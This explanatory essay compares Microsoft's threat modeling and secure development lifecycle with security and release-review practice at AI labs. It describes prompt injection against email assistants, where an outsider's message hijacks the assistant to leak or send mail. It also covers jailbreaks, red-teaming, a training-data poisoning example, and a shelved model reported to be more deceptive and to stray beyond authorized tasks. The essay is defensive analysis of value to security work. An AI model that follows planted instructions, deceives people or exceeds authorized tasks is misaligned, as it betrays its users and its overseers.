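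The order of the steps may also matter. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), an industrial case study, compared ranking risks at the start with ranking them at the end. People who ranked risks at the start found twice as many high-priority threats. Those who ranked them at the end found more lower-priority threats and finished early. The researchers saw no difference in how productively the two groups discovered high-priority threats.

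*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, reports that in almost every case at Microsoft the method exposed a design problem that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later. This is compatible with the student results, because a threat model can find some design flaws early and still miss others. It is therefore a poor basis for claiming that a design has no flaws left.

### The same email program with a language model

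Now suppose the company replaces the sorting program with an assistant built on a language model. The user tells the assistant in plain English, rather than through rules, to file the mail, answer routine questions and send invoices to the accountant. The assistant can read the whole mailbox and send messages.

The data flow diagram hardly changes, but the rules are no longer separated from incoming data. The user's instructions and a stranger's message now reach the model in one stream of text, so a sentence in the message can work as a new rule. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) calls this "instruction boundary collapse". Developers have tried to restore this separation by training models to give trusted instructions more weight and by screening incoming text for attacks. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), these defenses reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

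*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows only the victim's email address and controls only the content of the mail they send. The attacker has no password and hasn't broken into the victim's computer or mail server. In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a test that uses a simulated email assistant, the attacker gets in through the tools that read the inbox and gets data out through the tools that send, reply and forward.

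*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that the user of an email assistant gains nothing by attacking it, because the assistant has the same access as the user. An outsider might want to steal information, send mail in the user's name or hide messages from the user. Repeating the STRIDE analysis with an outsider as the attacker therefore gives different answers.

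| Threat | What the language model changes | Does the old countermeasure still help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Text in a message can pass for the user's own instruction | Partly. Checking senders stops forged addresses, but a stranger can attack under their own name |
| Tampering | A message can change what the assistant does without altering a stored rule | Hardly. There may be no stored rule to protect |
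| Repudiation | The user's account sends mail the user never asked for | Yes, if the log also records what the assistant had read |
| Information disclosure | The assistant can mail private data to a stranger | Hardly. Encryption protects the data on its way to the attacker too |
| Denial of service | A message can get the assistant to hide or delete other mail | Partly. Size limits still stop floods of junk |
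| Elevation of privilege | A stranger can use the user's power to send mail without any memory flaw | Partly. Length checks don't help with this, but limited privileges do |

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied STRIDE to OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on people's own computers. They had to split tampering into two categories, because untrusted text can get into the prompt and untrusted data can steer the agent's tools, for instance by changing which file it opens. These happen in different parts of the code, and a check written for one would miss the other. They left out repudiation and most denial of service, which are still threats, mainly because they were looking for flaws in source code.

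*ASTRIDE* (2025) adds an A to the six STRIDE categories for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection. The new category may remind a team to look for these attacks, but it weakens the link between threats and remedies. Prompt injection can lead to stolen data or deleted mail, which call for different countermeasures. The original six categories still describe the damage well enough, as long as the team remembers that a message can now cause all of it.

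The most durable countermeasures work regardless of what a message contains. If the assistant has no tool for sending mail, no message can make it send any. Wu and colleagues found a way to hijack all 63 email applications they tested, and the damage an attacker could do depended on each assistant's permissions. It therefore makes sense to start with permissions, and an assistant designed around them can still be useful.

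Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, had this kind of flaw in 2025. An outsider's email could cause a leak of internal data without the user clicking on anything, according to *EchoLeak* (2025). Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Each part of the system looked legitimate by itself, since Copilot was supposed to receive mail, look up documents the user could read and make requests to outside addresses.

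Hernan and colleagues warned about such cases long before anyone built an email assistant like this. They wrote that threats often appear only when people combine systems, and that nobody could yet show that separately safe parts stay safe together. A team that reviews its diagram one box at a time can easily miss a flaw like the one in Copilot.

### What Microsoft changed for AI

In February 2026 Microsoft announced that it was extending the SDL to AI, with threat modeling as one of the areas covered. Its detailed advice is in *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*.

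Threat modeling changes partly because a model can respond differently to the same input. An ordinary email program that blocks a forged invoice today will block an identical one tomorrow. An AI assistant might handle a malicious message safely 99 times and follow its instructions the next time, so testers have to repeat each test, as they do with jailbreaks.

The formula from 2003 ranks threats by multiplying likelihood by damage, so a near-certain nuisance (10 × 1) and a very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 10) get the same score. Microsoft now says that this doesn't work for very large systems. In a service with a billion interactions a day, a failure that occurs once in a million interactions happens 1,000 times a day. Microsoft wants teams to set priorities by how bad a failure would be, and to use its likelihood only to choose the response. People can review rare, severe failures by hand,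 while frequent ones need automatic controls.

A careful team could fix the old formula by counting expected failures per day instead of the chance of failure per message. Microsoft's new rule is cruder, but it makes it harder for someone in a hurry to dismiss a catastrophe as unlikely.

Microsoft also asks teams to plan for harm from normal use. Suppose the assistant summarizes a contract incorrectly and the user, trusting the summary, misses a deadline. A team working through STRIDE could easily overlook this because there is no attacker. Microsoft lists three common causes: people overestimate the system, use it for things it wasn't designed for, or accept wrong answers because the design makes mistakes hard to spot.

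An AI system also has many more entry points. An ordinary email program takes in messages and rules. An AI email assistant may also read attachments, calendar invitations, web pages and its own notes from earlier conversations, and a model update can change how it handles all of these. Microsoft advises teams to treat every place where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default, and to decide early what the system must never do, however useful it might be. For example, a team could rule that the email assistant must never forward a password-reset message, which is a good rule partly because a tester can check it.

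The advice looks sensible, though Microsoft gives no figures on whether teams that follow it build safer products. Microsoft also exaggerates how much the advice differs from earlier practice by claiming that traditional threat modeling assumed teams could remove risks completely. In 2003 Meier and colleagues told teams they might reasonably leave some threats unaddressed, and Shostack lists accepting a risk as one option.

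### When it's unclear what counts as a violation

Hernan and colleagues suggest that the biggest problem in designing secure software may be the lack of "security success criteria". A team can't prevent failures without some idea of what success looks like. Hernan and colleagues have decent criteria for ordinary software, such as that only the intended people can read or change the data. If a stranger receives an accountant's invoices, anyone who checks the recipient's address can see the failure.

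This mostly works for prompt injection too. A recruiter would object on learning that their assistant had approved a candidate because of hidden text in a CV. Some cases are less clear, such as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of a user who tells the assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender is requesting. The sender can then legitimately influence what the assistant looks up and sends, so the team has to decide which requests go too far. But the user is still there to ask, and the user's wishes largely settle the matter.

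In a jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden answer, so the user's wishes can't determine whether the AI should give it. STRIDE's threat categories fit jailbreaks badly. A student who gets an AI tutor to write a graded essay may not have impersonated anyone, changed any data or seen anything private. Elevation of privilege is the closest category, but the tutor isn't supposed to write graded essays for any student. The damage happens outside the system, when the student hands in the essay.

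Kohnfelder and Garg already knew that authorized users could misuse their access. They listed threats such as the "rogue administrator" separately from the six main ones, because customers would need policies and procedures as well as software to deal with them. Few Windows users administered a company's servers, whereas anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot.

*Security Mindset*, an essay by a security specialist with more than 20 years' experience, suggests that developers write at least three "abuser stories" for every new feature, each describing how someone could misuse it. In one example, a customer tries to pay −$100, hoping to get a refund. No honest customer would enter that amount, so engineers can block negative payments.

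An honest user of a model that finds vulnerabilities pastes in some code and asks what is wrong with it. In the abuser story, someone makes the same request about code that a hospital depends on, planning to attack the hospital. This is the specification problem: the lab wants to allow the first request and forbid the second, but the two may be identical word for word, so engineers can't block one without blocking the other.

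### Fable 5's four categories of cyber use

After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic described four categories of cybersecurity request and how its classifiers should treat each. Two of the categories cover "dual use" work, which can help both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data | Block |
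| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
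| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities | Allow |

Suppose someone gives Fable 5 the code of a mail server and asks it to find the security flaws. The request is low-risk if other models could easily find them and high-risk if they couldn't, but nobody knows which flaws are there until someone has looked. A classifier that checks the answer as well as the request would have access to what the model found, but it would still have to determine whether another company's model could have found it too.

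The right way to treat a request also changes over time. Anthropic gives a hypothetical example involving Log4Shell, a real vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new. A competitor's release can turn a high-risk request into a low-risk one overnight, even if Anthropic changes nothing. The email program is different, because a stranger should not be able to read the user's mail regardless of what other companies sell.

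It makes sense for the rule to depend on other models, because blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere protects almost nobody and takes a useful tool away from defenders. Anthropic also argues that defenders gain more than attackers when people find vulnerabilities and report them responsibly. But if every lab adopted the same rule, the least careful lab would set the standard for the rest, because once it released a model that could find a certain kind of flaw, the others could treat finding that flaw as low-risk.

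Anthropic says that whether a request for high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and what authorization they have. The text of a request is poor evidence of either, since anyone can claim to own a server.

The line between finding and fixing vulnerabilities is also unclear. Fixing a simple vulnerability is benign, but a programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it. That made it hard to judge the Amazon jailbreak, in which Fable 5 repaired code it had refused to review.

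The categories are still much better than a vague ban on helping hackers. Testers can write sample requests that are clearly harmful, such as for ransomware, or clearly harmless, such as for help installing patches, and mostly agree on how the classifier should treat them. For cases in between, they would first have to agree on who is asking and what competing models can do that month. When a lab reports how many harmless requests its classifier blocks, the figure therefore depends partly on how someone labeled these cases.

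Anthropic plans to find better ways to limit high-risk work to people it knows are legitimate, much as it already offers Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. It would then rely on verifying who is logged in, which software companies have done for decades, rather than on a classifier, which can't tell from the text whether a user is legitimate. Anthropic still wouldn't know what those people intend to do. An approved security tester who decides to attack a client would pose the same problem as a rogue administrator, a threat Kohnfelder and Garg thought software could do very little about.

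## The secure development lifecycle and the review before release

Threat modeling does little if most teams never do it. By 2001 a small group at Microsoft called the Secure Windows Initiative was going from team to team, giving training and helping with reviews. Michael Howard, one of its members, recalls in Microsoft's 2022 collection of memories from the period that this worked well but couldn't scale to the whole company. Between 2002 and 2004, top management required security work and assigned a separate team to check it.

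### The memo and the halt

In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, hit Microsoft products, and some customers began to reconsider using Internet Information Services (IIS), the company's web server. Late that year the developers of .NET, a new platform for writing software, stopped their normal work to look for security flaws. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, said in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that the developers had resolved to do nothing else until the product was secure enough to ship. By December Lipner's group had a plan to do the same with Windows, which had nearly nine thousand people working on it.

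So the halt was already coming when Bill Gates emailed every full-time employee on January 15, 2002. In the memo, reprinted in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), Gates praised the teams that had worked around the clock on patches, but said better design had to "dramatically reduce" the number of flaws that needed patching. He wanted computing to become as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone.

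Outsiders were skeptical. The Register suspected a "PR smokescreen", partly because Gates's example of good work was a change to the Outlook email program that Microsoft had made only after years of public embarrassment. In *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002), Adam Shostack, who later joined Microsoft, and Bruce Schneier replied that the company would have to earn trust, and offered a guide to judging its progress.

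In the last week of January, four people taught 8,500 others to write secure code, in ten sessions in a 950-seat room. On February 1, all of them stopped normal development. They built threat models, reviewed and attacked the code, and looked for features they could switch off or run with fewer privileges. Lipner's group had built a database to make sure an individual developer signed off on every file in Windows. By the end of March, the teams had a list of design changes and had begun fixing the flaws they had found. They then returned to their normal schedule to finish the work. Later that spring and summer, the developers of SQL Server, Exchange and Office each stopped normal development for a month or two.

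Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, reports that Gates put the cost of the effort at more than $100 million in six months, most of it from the halt. Patching was expensive too. *What security push?*, a post from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research center, reports that a Microsoft employee said responding to one major flaw often cost close to $1 million. If that unconfirmed figure is about right, the effort would pay for itself after preventing a hundred or so major flaws.

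### From requirements to servicing

During the halt, teams did work in two months that they should have spread over years. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) spread that work out over time again. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner dates the SDL's launch to July 2004, after senior management had approved it.

Microsoft's secure development lifecycle applied to any software that the company expected to handle personal information, run in an organization or connect to the internet. This was about 90% of its products, according to Howard in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005). The exceptions were products such as stand-alone games for young children, and even those were not allowed to weaken the security of Windows. Engineers on the covered products had to take security training every year.

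Lipner and Howard divide the process into six phases. The central security team in the last column grew out of the Secure Windows Initiative.

| Phase | What the product team must do | What the central security team does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | Set security goals and plan the work | Assigns an advisor, who recommends milestones and the conditions for release |
| Design | Build threat models and list every part of the product that outsiders can reach | Guides the team through the process |
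| Implementation | Follow coding standards, review code, and run tools that scan it or feed it malformed input | Reviews what the tools found |
| Verification | Hold a "security push" during public testing, with more reviews and tests, including of old code | Provides training and advice |
| Release | Answer a questionnaire and provide staff and information | Conducts the Final Security Review |
| Servicing | Fix reported flaws and learn from them | Investigates what caused them |

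Old code gets special attention in the verification phase because it dates from a time when attacks were different, and few of its developers knew much about security. In *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software*, Howard calls the age of code the best indicator Microsoft had of where vulnerabilities were likely to be.

The Final Security Review took place two to six months before the team finished the software, once it was stable. The reviewers interviewed the team and checked whether flaws recently reported in similar software also affected the product. They also reopened bugs that the team had decided were not security problems. Howard warns that engineers tend to dismiss a bug that only crashes a program, and that attackers can sometimes turn such a crash into full control. For a major version, the reviewers also ran a penetration test, sometimes with outside contractors.

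No product on the mandatory list could ship without this review. The reviewers told the product team and top management how well they thought the product would withstand attack, rather than giving it a simple pass or fail. They could also recommend going back to an earlier phase. The first review, of Windows Server 2003, significantly affected which features Microsoft switched on by default. The reviewers' influence depended on executives, who at that point were willing to listen.

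After release, the central team tried to learn from each flaw that outsiders found. Howard describes asking why Microsoft's own scanning tools had not prevented it. The tool might have missed the flaw or ranked it too low, or a person might have ignored a correctly ranked warning. The first two problems call for different changes to the tool, and the third calls for a change to the training.

Three features of the process seem worth copying. Teams could not opt out, someone outside the team checked the work, and Microsoft traced flaws to their causes and changed the earlier stages.

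### Whether the products became safer

In the best-known comparison, given by Naraine, Microsoft issued 62 security bulletins (public notices of flaws and patches) for Windows 2000, which it had built without the SDL, and 24 for Windows Server 2003, which went through most of it. Lipner and Howard compare the two systems over the year after each release, counting only bulletins in the two most severe categories. In an interview published by Microsoft (2005), Howard said critical or important vulnerabilities fell by 63%.

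They also report significant improvements in two older products that had gone through security pushes, comparing the 24 months before and after the resulting update for SQL Server 2000 and the 18 months before and after for Exchange 2000. (Naraine gives 62 and 24 for these products as well, which is almost certainly a slip, since the products and periods differ.) But by the second period, outsiders had already spent months finding the easier flaws, so some decline was likely anyway.

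IIS 6, the web server in Windows Server 2003, had one security bulletin in its first two years, for a component that Microsoft did not install by default. That is impressive for a product line that worms had recently attacked, but it is only one product.

Chance is unlikely to explain the Windows result. If both versions had produced bulletins independently and at the same underlying rate, a split as lopsided as 62 to 24 would occur less than once in 10,000 times. A bigger problem with the comparison is that Windows 2000 spent most of its first year in 2000, when Microsoft issued a record number of bulletins. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) counts 100 that year, 60 in 2001 and 72 in 2002, and Naraine gives 51 for 2003 and 45 for 2004. The steepest fall came before Gates wrote his memo, so some of the drop from 62 to 24 may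 have had nothing to do with the SDL.

Microsoft also assigned the severity ratings on both sides of the comparison. It had first rated the Windows 2000 bulletins on a three-level scale, and its staff rated them again after it added a fourth level. In *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004), a reply to critics of an earlier 292-day count, Microsoft promised that there had been "no trickery". That may well be true, but the people deciding which old bulletins counted as serious worked for a company that wanted the new product to look better.

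People had the same doubts about Windows Vista. Microsoft compared Vista's first year with that of Windows XP, and ITBusiness.ca reports the figures from Jeff Jones, a security strategist at Microsoft.

| First year after release | Windows XP | Windows Vista |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security bulletins | 30 | 17 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 65 | 36 |
| Known vulnerabilities still unpatched | 54 | 30 |

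Computerworld's *Microsoft: Vista 'most secure Windows'* gives XP a total of 129 vulnerabilities, ten more than the sum of these figures, but Vista has about half as many by either count. Vista also limited the damage from its remaining flaws. Of 23 bulletins through January 2008, 12 noted a smaller impact on people who ran Vista without administrator rights.

Attackers may have been less interested in Vista because companies were slow to adopt it. SC Magazine's *Microsoft Vista safer in first year than other operating systems* quotes a skeptic who knew of no business or federal agency running it and said nobody writes malicious software for a system without users. Gartner analyst John Pescatore told Computerworld that Vista was a major improvement over XP, but he would rather have measured what attackers were targeting and how much trouble the patches caused.

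Attacking the old and new versions equally hard avoids this objection. Dan Kaminsky, an outside researcher, did so with fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed files and watching for crashes. Lipner's *A Decade of SDL* reports that Kaminsky found 126 exploitable vulnerabilities in Office 2003 and 7 potential ones in Office 2010. Linux Today's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Office and OpenOffice compared* reports that Will Dormann of CERT independently found a steep decline too, but cautions that automatic tests reveal little about the real threat.

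This is the best evidence for the SDL, but it comes from a kind of test that Microsoft had prepared for. *Under The Kimono Of Office Security Engineering* (2010), a talk by Microsoft engineers, mentions that the SDL by then required half a million fuzzing runs without a failure before a product could ship, so Office 2010 was bound to do well on fuzzing. It is harder to know how much better it resisted other attacks.

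The SDL very probably made Microsoft's products harder to attack, since the bulletins, the outside tests and the experience of attackers all support that conclusion. James Forshaw, an outside researcher who has spent much of his career finding security flaws in Windows, wrote in Microsoft's 2022 collection that exploitable bugs had definitely become harder to find, though there were more places to look. But the size of the effect is unknown, and Microsoft still had serious security failures later.

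No one can tell which parts of the SDL reduced vulnerabilities. Howard thinks they all do, because Microsoft would otherwise have cut them, but he and Lipner had written in 2005 that the company had not yet removed any. By 2023 there were at least 28 methods for developing secure software, according to Poll's *Two decades of secure software development*. There is little data on what such methods achieve, according to a complaint on the Shostack + Friends Blog, so companies have to guess which practices are worth the money. An AI lab that wanted to copy only the effective parts of the SDL would also have to guess which ones they are.

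### What a penetration test can show

Lipner and Howard concluded that "penetration testing is not the way to achieve security," and expected this to surprise no experienced researcher. The central team considered threat modeling, code review, scanning tools and fuzzing much more thorough. The penetration test came at the end to help decide whether the product was ready.

The secure development lifecycle called for a team to redo its earlier work when the final test found many flaws, because that meant the earlier reviews had missed a lot. Suppose testers catch one in five of a product's flaws. If they find 10, the product probably had about 50, and a team that fixes only those 10 will ship about 40. Nobody knows the real proportion, but testers rarely catch close to all of the flaws.

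David Weston began at Microsoft as a penetration tester on Windows and later ran its operating system security. He recalls assuming at first that a company should keep hiring security engineers until its products were secure. He came to think that there would never be enough of them and that good security comes from good engineering.

This is awkward for AI labs, which do much of their pre-release safety work by red-teaming. When UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested up to late 2025, following the SDL would have meant going back to the training and the design of the safeguards, because blocking only the jailbreaks its testers found would have left the rest.

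When new attacks got past Anthropic's pair of classifiers, the company changed the design, as Lipner and Howard recommend. Its repair of Fable 5 was closer to fixing a single bug.

But AI labs have more reason than Microsoft did to rely on simulated attacks. Microsoft could put penetration testing last because its engineers had other ways to find flaws, starting with reading the code. A model's refusals don't come from code that engineers can read in this way. Trying the model out is still the main way to learn how it behaves, so a lab that cut back on red-teaming would often have nothing more thorough to replace it with.

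Labs can still change when and how they attack their own models. Fuzzing is also a form of attack, and Microsoft valued it because machines could do it early, often and on a huge scale. A lab can likewise run automated jailbreaks throughout training and save its human experts for techniques that automated tools would miss. Much of the system around a model is ordinary software, so the old security advice applies to it in full. A code review can catch mistakes like the programming error in one of Anthropic's classifiers before any tester does.

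### Release reviews at AI labs

AI labs have been building their own versions of the release review. Many publish a frontier safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the lab will test its most advanced models for and the safeguards it will require before releasing a model that has them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. This process resembles the Final Security Review but covers a much narrower set of harms. An email assistant that leaks its user's mail to strangers, for example, could fall outside all three categories.

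Labs also publish system cards, reports that accompany a new model and describe how the lab tested it and what it found. In this respect labs are more open than Microsoft was, since its Final Security Review was for the product team and management. But a lab could publish a system card with alarming results and still release the model the same day, because the card only reports on the tests and doesn't require the model to pass them.

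Microsoft's SDL for AI, announced in February 2026, covers threat modeling, protecting an AI system's memory, controlling what AI agents may access, releasing models, and shutting systems down safely. Microsoft wants teams to protect training data as carefully as source code, and gives the example of a login system based on image recognition. If an attacker tampers with the training data so that the system accepts a picture of a raccoon wearing a monocle, anyone can use that picture to log in to any account. Reviewing the program's code would not reveal the problem, so the lifecycle has to start with the data.

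The announcement is vaguer about enforcement. Microsoft describes the new SDL as "a way of working, not a checklist" and promises to refine its policies and training with feedback from real use, which preserves the habit of learning from mistakes. But the announcement doesn't specify which AI products must go through the process or mention a separate team that reviews them before release, and those were the parts of the old SDL that a busy product team could not avoid. Microsoft has not yet published any results from the new SDL.

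OpenAI gave a clearer sign that a review can stop a release. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters relayed that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. A canceled launch is much better evidence that a company will hold back an unsafe product than a policy promising to do so.

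OpenAI and Anthropic have both since given outside evaluators inside access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization agrees a scope with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

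None of these arrangements clearly has all three of the SDL's strengths.

| Practice | Mandatory scope | Independent reviewer | Root causes sent back to earlier stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Partly: the most advanced models, but only a few severe harms | Partly: OpenAI's is an internal group that advises leadership | Weak: mostly about adding safeguards |
| System cards | No: they report on tests and don't control release | No: the lab writes its own | Only if the lab chooses |
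| Microsoft's SDL for AI | Unclear, though it extends a mandatory process | Not mentioned | Yes, as a stated aim |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A single decision | Internal | Depends on what OpenAI changed in later training |
| METR inside Anthropic | No: Anthropic invited it | Yes | Possible, given the access |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | No: each has an agreed scope | Yes, subject to redactions and requests for delay | Possible within that scope |

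METR and the other assessors are more independent than Microsoft's central security team was. That team reviewed its own employer's products and reported to the executives who wanted to ship them. But Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners overstates the assessors' power. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and their regulator can order the bank to change. METR's main power is to publish its findings, which works only if customers, lawmakers or Anthropic's own staff care about them.

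The biggest gap is probably in tracing flaws back to the process that produced them. A release review produces a yes or no, and a lab may stop there, especially when a bit more safety training is enough for the model to pass. If a model deceives people in tests, the lab can train it until it passes without ever learning why it became deceptive. The next model may then have the same fault, or one that the test no longer detects. Microsoft's reviewers asked why their tools had missed each flaw so that they could correct the process, and the assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI may be well placed to ask why training produced the flaws they find.

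### Keeping up with releases

The Final Security Review depended on the software hardly changing in the two to six months before completion. Microsoft had time for this because about three years passed between Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003. It even delayed the new version for a security review in March 2002, according to eWeek's timeline of the period.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about two months after news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1. A six-month review of the new model would have had to start in May, and even a two-month review would have had to start around the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Microsoft acknowledges in its SDL for AI that model updates, new tools and changing agent behavior outpace traditional reviews, leaving less time to test a system and observe its long-term effects.

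Software companies ran into this problem years ago, when many switched from big releases every few years to small ones every few weeks. Poll points out that nobody can run a penetration test for every release, so more of the work has to happen earlier and automatically. Microsoft adapted the SDL by having teams do some tasks in every development cycle of a few weeks, rotate through others, and do the rest once per project.

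Labs could copy the automatic part of this process. The fuzzing rule for Office is a good model because it requires a fixed number of clean runs in a row, 500,000, which leaves managers little room to argue. By the same arithmetic as for repeated jailbreak attempts, the chance of *n* clean runs falls below 5% once the failure rate exceeds about 3/*n*. After 500,000 clean runs, the team can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 6 in a million inputs of that kind cause a failure. A lab could set a similar rule for automated jailbreaks or planted instructions and apply it to every update.

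Automated tests check only for certain kinds of flaw, and attackers look for inputs the tests left out. In October 2003 Microsoft fixed a flaw in the web version of Outlook. Less than five months later, researchers published a new type of attack that nobody had been looking for. It worked on the same product, which needed another patch. Automated tests would not have revealed this problem, so labs still need people to invent new attacks, even if those people can't examine every release.

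Sorting tasks by how often they must be done is harder for AI labs to copy. When a software team changes one feature, reviewers can concentrate on the changed code and whatever depends on it. In 2002 Microsoft could ask one developer to vouch for one file. Retraining a model can change its behavior anywhere, so reviewers can't limit themselves to a small part of it, and nobody can vouch for one part alone. A lab that updates its model every few weeks would have to repeat nearly all of its tests each time.

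Labs can repair a model they host for every user at once, which is their one argument for moving faster than Microsoft did. This makes a shorter review for jailbreaks reasonable if they do little damage before the lab fixes them. But a lab can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and a repair can't undo the harm if an assistant has sent someone's private mail to a stranger.

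The pace is also partly the labs' choice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

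## How software removed whole kinds of vulnerability

Much of the work in Microsoft's lifecycle went into finding flaws that engineers had already written. The strongest form of secure design makes a whole vulnerability class, meaning flaws with the same root cause, impossible or at least very hard to write. In two well-documented cases, SQL injection and memory errors, the industry spent many years on weaker measures before some companies removed the cause.

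### SQL injection and its fix

SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website lets customers check an order by typing its number. A careless programmer might build the command by joining two pieces of text:

```
command = "SELECT status FROM orders WHERE number = " + typed_text
run(command)
```

A customer who types 1042 gets the status of order 1042. But the database receives the command as one piece of text, with nothing to mark which part came from the programmer and which from the customer. Someone can therefore change the command by typing SQL instead of a number. This attack, called SQL injection, may let them read or delete every customer's orders.

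The parameterized version has a question mark where the customer's text will go, and the program sends that text separately:

```
command = "SELECT status FROM orders WHERE number = ?"
run(command, typed_text)
```

The database interprets the command before it puts the customer's text in place of the question mark. By then the command is fixed: look in one table, compare one column with one value, and return the status. The database can only compare the text with the stored order numbers, so someone who types SQL gets an error or no result.

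This works without anyone having to recognize an attack. Programmers have also tried to make input safe by removing or altering suspicious characters. CISA and the FBI, in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), call that approach brittle and warn that attackers can often get around it. (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.)

### Why the fix took so long to spread

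Jeff Forristal wrote the first public discussion of SQL injection in 1998, according to eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013). An IBM research manager told eWeek (2009) that criminals had worked out how to use it broadly only in the previous year and a half.

Many programmers were even slower to adopt the fix. MySQL, a popular database, introduced its version of parameterized queries in 2004, and by 2007 some specialists were calling SQL injection "unforgivable". According to David C, the attacks peaked around 2010. Yet in 2023 a criminal group used SQL injection to steal data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program. A security company counted 2,769 organizations and almost 95 million people affected, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

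David C considers SQL injection rare in websites today, but MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs software flaws, ranks it second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, up from third the year before. Both could be right, because MITRE's ranking covers all kinds of software, including products with few users. Only four of the SQL injection flaws in MITRE's data were on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

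Parameterized queries protect only the commands where programmers use them properly. SANS, a security training organization, gives an example of a programmer who uses the right tool but still joins the customer's text to the command, which brings the flaw back. A large application can contain hundreds of places to make this mistake. In *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), Google security engineer Christoph Kern argues that training can't solve the problem, because even experienced developers who understand the flaw sometimes make mistakes.

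Google therefore changed the tools its programmers use. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) explains that ordinary text carries no record of where it came from, so a database function can't check whether a customer wrote part of a command. Google created a type of text called TrustedSqlString, which programmers can build only from trusted sources such as the program's own code, and made its database functions accept only that type. If a programmer tries to add a customer's text to a command, the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects the code. The programmer has to use a placeholder for the customer's text instead.

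Hundreds of Google applications use these functions, and according to Kern, nobody has reported an SQL injection flaw in any of them for more than a decade. Google is describing its own products, but they are attractive targets, so the lack of reported flaws is strong evidence.

Google used the same approach against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser. Google once found tens of these flaws a year in each large application such as Gmail. Hundreds of applications built on its newer frameworks now average less than one report a year combined.

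### Partial defenses against memory errors

Memory errors include buffer overflows, like the one that let Slammer spread, and use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has released, which may already hold other data.

In the programming language C, a programmer can set aside room for 100 numbers and then write a 101st. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives a short program in which this mistake could change an unrelated number from 5 to 7. The mistake is worse when the neighboring item is a return address, which determines what the computer runs next. An attacker who can change it may be able to take over the program.

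Programmers never managed to find all of these mistakes, so vendors added defenses that make them harder to exploit. *SoK*, a 2013 survey of such defenses by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, explains why the main ones fell short.

| Defense | How it works | Why attackers can still succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stack canary | The program places a random value next to the return address and stops if that value changes | Some memory errors change the address without touching the canary |
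| Non-executable memory | The processor refuses to run anything stored in areas meant for data | Attackers can misuse code that is already in the program |
| Address randomization | The system puts code and data in unpredictable places | A memory error can also reveal where they are |

The survey lists six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that defeated both non-executable memory and randomization, in products including Firefox and Internet Explorer. These defenses still made attacks much harder, but they left the underlying mistake in the program.

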